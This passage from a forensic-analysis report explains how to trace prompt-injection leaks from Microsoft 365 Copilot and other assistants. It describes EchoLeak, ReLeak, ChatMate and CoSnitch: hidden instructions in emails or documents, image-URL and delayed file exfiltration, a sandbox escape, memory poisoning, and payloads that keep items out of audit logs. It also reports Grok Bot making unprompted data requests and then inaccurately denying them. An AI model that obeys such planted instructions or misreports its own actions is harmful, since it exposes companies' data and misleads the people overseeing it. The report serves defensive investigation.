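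Microsoft could have had good evidence of any leaks. In the final version of the attack, its own service relayed the stolen data. This hid the leak from the victim's company, but it also meant that every successful leak by that route passed through Microsoft's machines. If the service kept the full addresses it fetched, Microsoft could have searched them for requests that came from Copilot's pages and led to outside servers. This search would have worked however the attacker had worded the email.

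That search would have missed leaks by other routes, including the SharePoint version. It could also have gone back only as far as Microsoft kept the logs. If the service kept them for 90 days, for example, a search in mid-May would have reached only mid-February. The flaw was open from January at the latest until May, and nobody has said how long it existed before Aim found it.

Customers' mailboxes would be a weaker source, because Microsoft would have had to search private mail for text resembling Aim's payload, and an attacker could have used different words. Saved copies of Copilot's answers would be better, because each leak required an image address in the answer, but Microsoft's documentation indicates that the customer's settings determine whether copies are saved.

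The published statements don't identify which of these records Microsoft examined, if any. The finding would mean little if it rested on the absence of complaints. SiliconANGLE reports that the leak gave no visible sign to users or administrators, so Microsoft should have expected few complaints even if attackers had used the flaw for months.

Sources disagree on whether a Copilot setting could have prevented the attack. According to Aim's landing page, organisations could set Copilot to ignore outside emails. A company that had done so before January 2025 would have had good reason to rule out an attack on itself without relying on Microsoft. But Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented it. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft introduced such options with its fixes, which would explain the contradiction and mean that no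 company had the setting while the flaw was open.

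## ReLeak, ChatMate and CoSnitch, 2026: effects separated from their source

In EchoLeak, the data left as Copilot's answer loaded, so the time of the leak pointed to the right conversation. Three attacks published in 2026 weakened that connection. One delayed the leak, another let the attacker send new instructions later, and a third stored the instructions in Copilot's memory for use in other conversations.

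### ReLeak: a file that leaked after the conversation

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The same team, then called Aim Labs, had found EchoLeak. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes how all three ReLeak attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an outside email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary request. The employee does not have to open the email or grant any permission.

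The attacks differ in how the data gets out. One uses an image that the employee's browser requests through Bing, as in SearchLeak, but the employee doesn't have to click anything. Another makes Copilot run code that sends the data straight to the attacker's server. According to Microsoft's documentation, the environment where that code runs has no network traffic in or out, so an investigator who trusted the documentation would have wrongly dismissed the code as the way the data got out.

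The remaining attack works with a delay. Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file in OneDrive or SharePoint, and Microsoft's servers later process it in the background. According to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, the file contains a link that the servers follow during this processing. In Cato's tests, the data reached the attacker's server one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file.

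By then, the employee may have closed Copilot or moved on to another subject. Her company's network records would probably contain no trace of the leak, because the request went from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser at least contacted Teams or Bing.

### What ties the late request to the email

Neither Antipov nor Pravda.ru explains how Cato established that the email caused a request made several minutes after the conversation. But the test they describe would have produced good evidence, most of which does not depend on timing.

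As in EchoLeak, the address of the researchers' server is strong evidence that their email was the source. It isn't quite enough on its own, because mail systems often open links in incoming messages to check them for malware, and such a scan could also send a request from one of Microsoft's machines. But a scan would request the link as the attacker had written it. If the request contained private data, something with access to the employee's files must have added that data to the address, and Copilot is the obvious candidate. The request also can't have come from Word loading the link for a reader, since nobody had opened the file.

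The saved file would connect the conversation to the request. It should contain the address that Microsoft's servers contacted, and its creation time should match the time of the conversation. A victim could look for this file too, because it would stay in storage until someone deleted it.

The instructions came from the email and the data came from whatever Copilot had read, but the employee might mistake the file for the source. The file would contain the attacker's address and a copy of the stolen data, and it would probably appear under her name. An investigator who examined only the file might conclude that she had prepared it to send company data to an outsider.

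Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), on a Portuguese-language forensics site, recommends matching the email, the user's request and the outgoing request. It advises investigators to check four kinds of record: outside emails from the period, Copilot answers that contain image addresses, the browser's requests to outside domains, and Copilot's searches of mailboxes and files. This advice is sensible for an image attack, although the browser would not contact the attacker's domain if Bing were the relay. The saved-file attack does not require an image in the answer or any request from the browser, so investigators should also check the files that Copilot created. As with EchoLeak, they should not limit the search to recent emails.

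### Why matching by time can mislead

An investigator who knows about the delay might list every conversation that ended between one and eight minutes before the request. The average length of that list is easy to calculate:

conversations on the list = conversations ending per minute × 7

In a hypothetical large company whose employees finish ten Copilot conversations a minute, the list would have about 70 entries. If Copilot saved a file in one conversation out of 20, checking for saved files would reduce the list to three or four. This example shows why the content of the request matters more than its time. A password that only one employee could read would leave only her conversations to check.

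Even with only one user, it can be hard to tell which conversation caused a leak. Suppose Ines asks Copilot about leave, and it retrieves the malicious email and saves a file. That conversation ends at 10:30. She then asks about a supplier in a second conversation, which ends at 10:34, and the attacker's server receives the data at 10:36. Both conversations fit the delay, and an investigator who chose the more recent one would look for the payload among the supplier's messages.

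The delay can also spoil a with-and-without test. An investigator might run the request with the email present, delete the email, and run the request again three minutes later. If the data from the first run arrives after the second run has ended, Copilot will seem to have leaked it without the email, and she would wrongly rule the email out as the source. She could avoid this by using a different dummy password in each run, so that the leaked password would show which run it came from. She should also delete the file from the first run in case Microsoft's servers process it again.

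If nothing arrives, she has to decide how long to wait. The longest delay in Cato's tests was eight minutes, but a later one could be longer. If Cato timed *n* leaks, and the next delay comes from the same distribution, the chance that it is the longest is 1 in (*n* + 1). After nine tests, that would be 1 in 10. Antipov does not report how many tests Cato ran, so she can't calculate this chance, and waiting exactly eight minutes would be unwise.

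Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Like Aim's work on EchoLeak, this could leave many similar payloads in one mailbox, which makes distinctive markers even more important. Cato could also have used the agents' results to measure how often Copilot refused, but Antipov gives no success rate.

Cato reported the attacks to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Antipov lists the release dates in order but does not match them to the three attacks, so a company with a suspicious request from October cannot tell from his article whether the saved-file attack still worked then. When Cato published, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

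### ChatMate: instructions that arrived later

Microsoft had already fixed one way out of Copilot's code environment that year. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), published on 30 July by the security company Rubrik's Zero Labs, describes an attack that escaped the environment through the flaw CVE-2026-32193. SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) reports that the head of the lab discussed the attack at the Black Hat conference in August.

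The attack starts with a Word document that looks like a routine business document but contains hidden instructions. The victim uploads it and asks Copilot to fill in some details. Copilot then runs the attacker's program, which escapes from the isolated environment and connects to the attacker's server.

The document also instructs Copilot to treat the program's output as instructions and to send the results back to the program. The attacker can now type a request, which reaches Copilot as program output. Copilot carries it out with the victim's permissions and returns its answer, which the attacker reads before deciding what to ask next. This can continue until the attacker stops or Copilot reaches its turn limit. Rubrik Zero Labs calls the technique remote prompt execution.

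The team acknowledges that Reprompt, an earlier attack by Varonis, worked similarly. Its server also chose each new instruction based on Copilot's previous answer, but the published account describes continuous data theft and does not show a person typing requests of their choice.

Rubrik Zero Labs simulated the connection to the attacker in its video because Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the recording. The team says everything else in the video is real. The video is good evidence that Copilot would follow instructions disguised as program output, but it doesn't show data reaching a real attacker. The team writes that it had earlier sent uploaded documents out over the internet. Its write-up illustrates the attacker's screen but includes no log from the receiving server.

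The team reported the flaws on 10 February 2026, and Microsoft completed the fixes in mid-April. If the video was recorded after the fixes and Copilot really followed the document's instructions in it, then Microsoft had blocked the route for sending data out without stopping Copilot from following those instructions.

### What the document caused

The document caused everything that followed, in the sense that none of the attacker's later requests would have reached Copilot without it. Copilot would normally treat a program's output as data, such as the total of a column, but the document made it treat the output as instructions.

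But a company could not tell from the document why Copilot searched for, say, payroll figures instead of the victim's calendar. The attacker chose that later, perhaps after reading an answer that mentioned payroll. A company investigating ChatMate would have to find both sources of instructions, the document and the attacker's later messages. It could use the document to learn how the attacker got in and to help find others who had received it, and the messages to learn what the attacker wanted and to help work out what had leaked.

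The Einstein test in 2023 also used one text to bring in another, but Greshake and colleagues had written the second text beforehand, so they could reread it after the test. In ChatMate, the later instructions do not exist until the attacker types them.

This makes it harder to repeat the incident. If an investigator uploads the document again while the attacker's server is offline, Copilot will receive no further instructions, and the document may look harmless. If the server is online, the attacker may ask for something different. She would do better to check whether Copilot runs the program when it reads the document, since this does not depend on what the attacker types. She could then compare the result with a copy of the document without the hidden text.

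### Where the later instructions would appear

The attacker's server could keep every request and answer. On the victim's side, the best evidence would be a saved copy of what the program returned to Copilot. A record of only what the victim typed and Copilot's final answer could omit all the attacker's instructions, because the victim did not type them and the document contains an instruction not to mention the program. Rubrik Zero Labs does not discuss whether Microsoft saves program output.

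A list of the items Copilot accessed would be useful even without the instructions. Filling in a form does not usually require payroll files and a colleague's emails, so finding them on the list would suggest that Copilot was following someone else's instructions. The investigator would know which items might have been exposed, but not what the attacker asked for or which parts left the company.

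Records of outgoing connections could add the time and the destination. Microsoft would have to provide them, because the connection started on its machines, not on the victim's computer. If the traffic was encrypted, the records would not contain the attacker's words.

*Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), a summary from the same lab, calls the attack nearly impossible to detect. It may well be that hard to notice while it is happening, but tracing it to the document should be easier, because the victim uploaded the document herself and the hidden text is still in it.

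That advantage depends on how the attack begins. Rubrik Zero Labs writes that an email could start the same process, as in EchoLeak, but it demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded document. With an email, the victim might not know that Copilot had read anything from a stranger, and the investigator would have to find the first source as well as the later instructions.

### CoSnitch: an instruction kept in memory

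An attacker using ChatMate needs an open connection, but Varonis' *CoSnitch* (18 August 2026) describes an attack that can keep affecting Copilot after the attacker has left. The attack works on the consumer version of Copilot, which people can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the vulnerability's catalogue number, CVE-2026-24301, and reports that Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers.

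In one part of CoSnitch, as in SearchLeak, the victim clicks a link that contains the attacker's instructions. But Varonis also found an indirect prompt injection, in which a user asks Copilot to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. Copilot produces an ordinary summary and saves the attacker's text in its memory without telling the user.

In one of Varonis's examples, the attacker uses text on a page to tell Copilot that a known software flaw poses no risk. Suppose a user has Copilot summarise the page in March, then asks in June whether she needs to install an update for that flaw. Copilot might tell her she doesn't. The page would not be in the June conversation, and the attacker could have deleted it months earlier.

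The attack would also leave no outgoing request to trace, because it would have given her false information without stealing anything. It would affect something outside Copilot only if she followed the advice and left the software unpatched.

Varonis lists the steps by which the page's text supposedly gets into memory, including a call to an internal function. Varonis is an outside team, so it presumably inferred those steps. It could observe only the page that Copilot had read and the text that then appeared in memory. Those two observations are enough to identify the page as the source in a test where the researchers wrote the text themselves.

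The sample page also asks Copilot to confirm the change by using a particular word in its next answer. The word is common enough that an assistant might use it anyway, so it is a much weaker marker than the cows in Narayanan's biography. The text in memory is better evidence because it lasts and contains the instruction itself.

### Finding the page behind the memory

To test whether the saved memory caused the bad advice, the investigator could delete it and repeat the June question. She should copy the text first, because it is her best evidence. Removing or blocking the web page would not show what caused the June answer, because Copilot no longer needs the page. If she still got the bad advice afterward, she might wrongly decide that the page had nothing to do with it.

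To show that the page was the original source, she would have to start with an empty memory, ask Copilot to summarise the page, and see whether the same text appeared. That test would have worked only while the page was online and before Microsoft fixed the flaw. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis does not say whether the fix removed text that Copilot had already saved. If it did not, an instruction saved in March could still affect answers in September, when nobody could repeat the attack that had put it there.

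The saved text may not show where it came from. In the memory attack that Embrace The Red describes, CVE-2026-24299, the saved note contained a server address, but a sentence claiming that a software flaw is harmless contains no such clue. It might have come from a web page, from a malicious link, which Varonis says could also make Copilot write to memory, or from the user, who might have asked Copilot to remember it.

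Varonis writes that the only record of the change is on Copilot's memory settings page. This seems too strong, because the user asked Copilot to summarise the web page, and her chat history may still contain that request and the page's address. Varonis lists earlier Copilot messages among the data that an attacker could steal, so Copilot must keep at least some of them. An investigator who found odd text in memory could search old conversations for pages that the user had asked Copilot to read. Varonis is more convincing when it says that ordinary security software would not notice the change. Changing the password and re-enrolling the device, which are common responses to a break-in, would not remove the text.

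### Copilot's explanations of itself

Varonis found the malicious link partly by questioning Copilot. When its researchers asked how a link could run a prompt without the user pressing anything, Copilot said this was impossible. They kept asking why, and in one refusal Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that had once allowed it and described the protections that were supposed to have disabled it.

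The researchers then built a link with that setting, and the prompt ran as soon as the page opened. Copilot's explanation was correct that the setting existed but wrong that it no longer worked. The explanation gave the researchers something to test, and the working link was the evidence. Varonis does not report how many of Copilot's other claims it tested or how many were false, so this result does not show that Copilot generally describes itself accurately.

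An investigator might likewise ask Copilot which email had made it search a mailbox. The reply could be a useful lead, but the model would generate it from the context, as it does its citations, and a payload in that context could influence it. She could open any email named in the reply and look for instructions that matched the search. A denial that Copilot had followed any email would be very weak evidence, since its replies had also included a denial that a link could run a prompt by itself.

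## What the assistants' own records show

A company that doesn't trust Copilot's explanation of its own behavior can check Microsoft's audit records. Microsoft creates these automatically for its own Copilot products if the company has auditing switched on, so they should exist even if nobody expected an attack. An administrator can read them without having planted anything, which makes them a natural starting point for a real victim.

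### What Microsoft records

One record typically covers a single prompt and Copilot's response. The most useful field is AccessedResources, a list of the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed for the request, each with an identifier, a name and a type. The record can also show whether Copilot read, created or changed the item, and whether the attempt succeeded. For an email, the identifier is the message's ID in Outlook, which should help an administrator find the message.

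Two flags in Copilot's records concern attacks. XPIADetected is true if Microsoft's systems detected an injection in an item Copilot accessed. JailbreakDetected marks an attempt in the user's prompt to make the model break its rules. SearchLeak's instructions were in the user's prompt, so only JailbreakDetected could have marked them, and a request to find an email may not look like a jailbreak.

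A missing injection flag does not mean that Microsoft checked the item and found it clean. Microsoft's documentation did not list the flag in November 2025 but did by February 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, which describes the record's structure for programmers, still omitted it in April 2026. Even a flag marked false would not rule out an injection in an email like Aim's.

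The audit record omits the text of the prompt and the response, but administrators may be able to read that text in Microsoft's Activity Explorer. For agents that companies build themselves in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that Activity Explorer "attempts to retrieve" the chat text. An investigator may therefore have a complete audit record but not the conversation.

A file that the user already has open may appear in a different field, Contexts, which describes where the user was working. In one of Microsoft's two sample records, someone uses Copilot in Word, and the open document appears under Contexts while AccessedResources is empty. An investigator who searched only AccessedResources could miss a malicious document like the one Rehberger's user had open when she typed "hi there".

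The sample may not be a faithful copy of a real record. It is dated December 2023, but its message identifiers look like millisecond timestamps, which would put them in May 2024. The sample shows how a record can be laid out, but is weak evidence that Copilot always treats an open file this way.

The records contain even less about web pages. If Copilot searched the web, the record lists BingWebSearch in a field for plugins. That field can hold the plugin's name, identifier and version, but not the query or the pages Copilot read. An investigator would know that a web page could have been the source, but not which one.

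The fields bear on the four claims as follows:

| Claim | Relevant fields | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieved the item | AccessedResources, with the action and its success or failure; Contexts for an open file | Whether the list is complete |
| The payload reached the model | XPIADetected, if true, supports the presence of a payload in the item | Which passages entered the context, and whether a filter removed the payload first |
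| The payload changed what the model did | No direct evidence, though an item unrelated to the request is a clue | Why Copilot accessed each item, and in what order |
| The action had an effect outside the assistant | No direct evidence, though the record may show that Copilot created or changed a file | Whether any data reached an outside server |

The missing order matters for the third claim because the order of events pointed to the spreadsheet in Logue's attack. An audit record has one time for the whole interaction and, as documented, none for the individual items. If the spreadsheet and the emails appeared in the same record, an investigator could not tell from it which came first.

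Some conversations may leave no record. Microsoft says on another page that it does not support auditing of Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. This limit may be out of date, because the same page says that the logs omit changes to Copilot's settings, and the main documentation contradicts that.

### The file missing from the log

In 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could read a file without the access appearing in the audit log. He discovered this by accident on 4 July, when he was generating audit records to test a product Pistachio was developing and noticed that some accesses were missing.

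Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how he then produced the omission deliberately. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file in the ordinary way, the log showed that Copilot had accessed the file. When he asked for a summary without a link to the file, he still got the summary, but the log was empty. He says this worked on any file, including those he had not previously accessed through Copilot.

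Korman shows both requests and both logs, but doesn't say how many attempts he made. He also has no screenshot of the omission happening by chance, because Copilot had shortened his chat history. He has good evidence that the omission can be caused deliberately, but weaker evidence for his conclusion that any organisation using Copilot probably had an incomplete log.

It is also unclear whether the log lacked any record of the conversation or only left out the file. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in the contents of audit events for files stored in SharePoint Online, which suggests that Copilot still created a record but left the file out. If so, an investigator could tell from the log that someone had used Copilot at 10:42, which she could not do if there were no record.

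SharePoint's ordinary access log would probably not have filled the gap. Korman explains that when Copilot opens a file for a user, the access appears as a Copilot interaction, not as the user opening the file. He thinks this is correct, since the user never opened it herself. But it means the Copilot record may be the only evidence that the file was accessed.

Korman reported the problem at once. Microsoft marked his report as "reproducing" on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. Office 365 IT Pros dates his article to 19 August.

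Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and did not give it a CVE catalogue number like the one EchoLeak has. It first told Korman this was because customers did not have to do anything to get the fix, and later that it gives such flaws a number only when they are critical. Korman accepts that the second reason matches Microsoft's policy, though he disagrees with the policy. Microsoft told him on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports the same decision, but relies on Korman's account.

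The decision matters long after the fix because a company investigating a leak from early 2025 might reasonably assume its audit log is complete, and would not learn otherwise by searching the CVE catalogue. Korman does not report that Microsoft restored the missing entries.

The flaw may also have been old. In an update to his article, Korman writes that Michael Bargury of Zenity had found and disclosed it a year earlier, and links to a talk by Bargury. That would place the discovery around Bargury's Black Hat demonstrations in August 2024. Korman does not say whether Bargury reported it to Microsoft privately or only described it in public. If the date is right, the omission was possible throughout the months in 2025 when EchoLeak is known to have worked.

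### When the attacker can influence the record

Korman's article does not explain why leaving out a link also removed the file from the log. The most likely explanation is that the logging software built its list of files at least partly from the references in Copilot's answer. If so, a payload that suppressed a reference could also change the audit log.

A log that the software writes during retrieval would not have this weakness, because the model has not yet produced any output at that point. The payload could still affect later searches, but it could not remove the log's entry for the item that contained it.

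If a record depends on references, it is least reliable in exactly the cases where an attacker has a reason to suppress them. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that Copilot did or did not retrieve a certain email, and then finds that the record does not list it. If the record omits a share *m* of the emails that Copilot retrieves, and never lists one that it did not retrieve, then:

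probability that Copilot retrieved the email = *m* ÷ (1 + *m*)

If the record omits one in ten ordinary emails, a missing entry lowers the probability from 50 per cent to about 9, and she can reasonably move on to other possible sources. If it omits 19 in 20 emails that contain an instruction not to mention them, a missing entry lowers the probability only to about 49 per cent, so she learns almost nothing from it. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on their exact values. In either case, an email's appearance in the record is still good evidence that the assistant retrieved it.

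Korman's finding lends some support to Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak's instruction not to cite the email also defeated security logging. It does not prove the claim, because Korman typed his request himself and his test concerned a link to a file. Nobody has published a test of whether an instruction planted in an email could keep that email out of the log.

Microsoft's documentation is unclear about what the record now includes. According to the main page, AccessedResources covers everything Copilot "accessed" for a request, but the page with the sample records refers to files and documents Copilot "used" to respond. An email that Copilot retrieved but did not draw on would fit the first description but perhaps not the second. A company could check by asking Copilot to summarise a harmless file without mentioning the file, then looking for it in the audit record.

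### Grok Bot's denial

An assistant can also act when its user has asked for nothing. Grok Bot is xAI's assistant for companies, and employees can connect it to their mail, calendars and other accounts. NewCore's press release of 17 November 2026, *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't*, reports that two of these bots made 31 unprompted requests to such services over five days.

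NewCore sells the product that recorded the requests, a gateway that handles an assistant's calls to other services. The gateway held each request for the account's owner to approve on a phone, and rejected it after three minutes without an answer. None of the 31 requests reached any data. NewCore noticed the first bot because the gateway sent the bot's owner approval prompts for requests the owner had not made. The company then set up a second bot on another employee's account to see whether the same thing would happen, and it did.

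The second owner gave the bot some work and turned down four offers to repeat tasks automatically. Their last conversation ended at 16:14, according to BuzzArena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*. At 7:46 the next morning the bot tried to read the owner's Google Calendar, and a minute later it tried Gmail and GitHub. It began another series of attempts at 11:13. That afternoon the owner asked the bot what it had done. It checked its history and replied that it had not touched any of these services and had been inactive overnight, but NewCore's log contained twelve requests from that morning.

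The bot's detailed answer also falsely said that nothing had blocked any of its requests. NewCore found that the requests came from background activity on the platform's servers, which does not appear in the chat history. The bot could look up only what the platform had kept for it. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* reports that this gap probably produced the false answer, and that there is no need to assume the bot meant to deceive.

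That makes an assistant's denial weak evidence even when no attacker has influenced the assistant. If the assistant answers from its history, its denial adds no evidence beyond that history, so an investigator would do better to read the history herself. Asking again will not help if the history is incomplete. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* reports that the bot gave its answer after checking twice.

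xAI's support team told NewCore that the requests came from a built-in feature that looks for work to offer the user, so a planted instruction was not the cause here either. An investigator who assumed that an unexplained attempt to read a mailbox was an attack could have searched the owner's mail for a payload that did not exist. In a large mailbox, she might well have found a message suspicious enough to blame.

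In some of Rehberger's attacks on Copilot, a search the user didn't request is good evidence of a planted instruction. It is weaker evidence when the assistant also starts searches on its own, but a match between the search and the wording of a particular email would still be strong evidence.

Some press accounts make the bot sound more disobedient than NewCore does. UA.News, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says the employee had discovered the background checks and told the bot four times not to act on its own. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* says the bot carried on after being told to stop. In NewCore's account, the owner declined four offers of recurring check-ins. The owner could easily have declined them without knowing that a separate background feature existed.

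Nearly all of this rests on the log of one company, which has an obvious interest in concluding that businesses need a gateway. But a later change to the product supports the central claim. On 12 November, xAI added a setting that lets administrators switch the check-ins off, and left them on by default. The count of 31 requests is less informative because every request failed, so some may have been retries. NewCore does not say whether any were.

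The gateway's log was useful because neither the bot nor its platform wrote it. It recorded what each bot requested and when, but not why, and NewCore learned the reason only from xAI. A Copilot customer probably could not get an equivalent log, because Copilot reaches a company's mail and files through Microsoft's own services, which leaves no obvious place for an outside gateway.

### An invented leak, reconstructed from the records

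Suppose a supplier's salesman quotes the exact maximum price that Ines's company had decided to pay for a contract. The figure is in one spreadsheet, which Ines and three colleagues can open. The company asks Tomas, an administrator, to find out whether Copilot leaked it. He has planted nothing and cannot see anyone else's server.

Tomas starts with the four employees' audit records for the past month. Microsoft's search tool cannot filter by AccessedResources, so he exports all 1,900 records and searches the file for the spreadsheet's name. Three records contain it. In two of those, it appears under Contexts, because the colleague who maintains the spreadsheet had it open in Excel while using Copilot.

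The third record is from Ines's conversation in Copilot Chat at 10:42 on 9 September. Under AccessedResources it lists the company's travel policy, the spreadsheet and an email called "Trade fair guide". Copilot read all three, and the injection flag is false for each. Tomas uses the email's identifier to find the message. It came from outside the company and contains hidden text instructing an assistant to look up the company's price limits and put them in the address of an image.

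Copilot accessed both the email and the spreadsheet while answering one prompt. If Copilot followed instructions contained in the email, the email was the source of the instructions and the spreadsheet was the source of the data.

The second and third claims are harder to establish. The record lists the email but not the passages that reached the model, and it does not show whether Copilot opened the spreadsheet before or after the email. Ines remembers asking about hotels for a trade fair. Tomas has good reason to think that Copilot followed the hidden text, because that text calls for a list of price limits and a question about hotels does not. But he is relying on Ines's memory of her prompt. If she had also asked what the company could afford to spend, Copilot might have opened the spreadsheet to answer her.

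If the saved conversation showed that Copilot's answer contained an image address with the price in it, and the address matched the one in the email, Tomas would have strong evidence for both claims. He looks for the text in Activity Explorer and finds that the company never enabled the policy that would have captured it.

If the same thing had happened before August 2025, Tomas might have had much less evidence. If the email had also contained an instruction not to mention it, and the omission that Korman found extended to emails, the record would have listed only the travel policy and the spreadsheet. Tomas would have seen that Ines's Copilot had opened a confidential file for no apparent reason, and he might have suspected her.

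Even with the email, Tomas cannot establish the fourth claim. The audit record has no field for a request to an outside server, so he does not know whether the image loaded, whether Microsoft blocked it, or whether the data left later by another route. The salesman's figure shows that the price got out, but any of the four employees who could open the spreadsheet could have told the salesman. To connect the leak to Copilot, Tomas would need a record of the outgoing request with the price in its address.

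## Tests that remove or replace the suspected source

Tomas has an email whose hidden text matches what Copilot did, but no proof that Copilot followed it. He could get better evidence from an experiment. He would copy the travel policy, the spreadsheet and the email into a test account, ask about hotels for the trade fair, and check whether Copilot's answer contained an image address with the price in it. Then he would remove the email and ask again.

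### How large the effect is, and how certain

The effect of a source is the difference between two probabilities, with everything else kept the same:

effect = probability of the action with the source present − probability of the action with the source absent

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) scores retrieved documents in the same way, using a claim in the answer where Tomas would use an action.

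Because Copilot's answers vary, Tomas has to estimate both probabilities by repeating the question. Suppose the image address appears in nine of ten runs with the email and in none of ten without it. His estimate of the effect is 0.9. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, *p*, that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the email made no difference, any nine of the 20 runs could equally well have been the ones that leaked, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20. In ten of those ways, all nine leaks fall in the runs with the email, and in another ten they all fall in the runs without it:

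*p* = (10 + 10) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.0001

The email almost certainly makes a difference, but ten runs without it and without a leak don't show that Copilot never leaks in its absence. The true rate could be as high as about 26 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent limit, because at that rate a set of ten runs would still produce no leaks about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Tomas would need 59 runs without a leak to bring that limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

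A weaker effect is harder to establish. If the leak appeared in three of ten runs with the email and none of ten without it, *p* would be 0.21. With ten runs on each side, Tomas needs at least five leaks with the email and none without it to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Yun and colleagues' test in the simulated bank was too small to reach that threshold, because with two runs on each side, *p* would have been 0.33 even if the incident had recurred both times with the suspect record and neither time without it.

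These calculations assume that one run does not influence the next, so Tomas should start a new conversation for each run and check that Copilot has not saved anything to its memory. He should also alternate runs with and without the email, so that any change Microsoft makes partway through affects both sets of runs.

### Keeping everything else the same

Deleting an email can change more than one item in the context, because if Copilot retrieves a fixed number of items, another will take the email's place. Tomas could get a cleaner comparison by removing only the hidden text from the email. The sender, subject and visible wording would stay the same, so Copilot should still retrieve the email, unless it matched the question because of the hidden text.

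RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested two versions of Eve's false sales report on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. When the report contained no instructions, Copilot presented it alongside Alice's genuine one. They then added a sentence claiming precedence over all other documents, and Copilot mentioned only Eve's report. Both versions contained the false figures, so the added sentence is the likely cause of the change. The result was the same whether the sentence came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the report, though they do not say how many times they asked Copilot.

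The answer printed in the paper complicates this conclusion. Its revenue figures are again Alice's, and only the percentage declines and the plan to shut down sales come from Eve. Unless this is a mistake in the paper, Copilot was still using Alice's report after it stopped mentioning the report.

### Deleted documents that still affected answers

A with-and-without test can also give a wrong result because adding or deleting a document takes time to affect Copilot's answers. RoyChowdhury and colleagues filled a SharePoint site with documents generated from a public dataset, planted or deleted a document, and repeated the same question until Copilot's answer changed.

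With 100 genuine documents on the topic, one planted document that claimed precedence took 74 seconds to affect the answer. With 500 genuine documents and 50 planted ones, this took 406 seconds. Documents meant to make Copilot refuse to answer took up to 712 seconds.

Deletion took effect more quickly, but not immediately. Copilot's answers included information from a malicious document for about 42 seconds after the researchers deleted it, and for about 74 seconds when they removed only the malicious text. For genuine content, the times were 164 and 183 seconds. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delay to a stored index that Copilot searches instead of the documents. They do not explain why genuine content lasted longer. In their example, Copilot still cited the deleted file, but the link no longer worked.

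Tomas might wrongly rule the email out if he deleted it and still saw the leak half a minute later, or if he added it, asked his question at once and saw no leak. The 2024 figures are not a reliable guide to how long he should wait, because they are for SharePoint files and Copilot may have changed. He could measure the delay by putting a harmless made-up word in the email and asking Copilot about it until the word appears in, or disappears from, the answer.

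### Several copies of one payload

Removing one passage at a time fails to identify the source when an email contains several copies of the payload, as EchoLeak's did. If three passages contain the same instructions and any one of them is enough to cause the leak, removing a single passage will have no effect, although removing all three would stop the leak.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods in their tests of TracLLM, which traces an output to passages in the context. They inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in each long document, divided the document into 100-word passages, and had each method name the five passages most responsible for the resulting false answer. On one set of documents, removing each passage in turn found only 13 per cent of the malicious passages, while giving the model each passage on its own found 77 per cent. The results differed because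 each copy of the instruction was enough to produce the false answer without the others.

Innocent repetition causes the same problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested 157 facts in long documents by hiding the passage that stated the fact, its copies, or both. Every estimate of the copies' effect exceeded 22 percentage points, even at the lower end of its margin of error. Hiding random lines of the same area, as a control, changed only 3.7 to 10.1 per cent of answers. A company's price limit could easily appear in a spreadsheet, a presentation and an old email, so Tomas should search for copies before he concludes that removing the spreadsheet has no effect.

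Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with copies better. The method adds the passages to an empty context one at a time and credits the passage that first makes the leak possible. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With three identical payloads, the one added first gets the credit, and each is first in a third of the orders, so each has a value of one third. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers the same problem with three AI agents that give identical answers. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so a method based on single removals gives none of them credit.

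### A leak that needs both a payload and a secret

Removing one item at a time exaggerates each item's share when the leak needs two items. If Tomas removes either the email with the payload or the spreadsheet with the price, the price no longer leaks. Each item therefore has an effect of 1, as if it were solely responsible. Their Shapley values are one half each, because each item completes the leak in half of the possible orders of adding them. Neither calculation shows which item contained the instructions.

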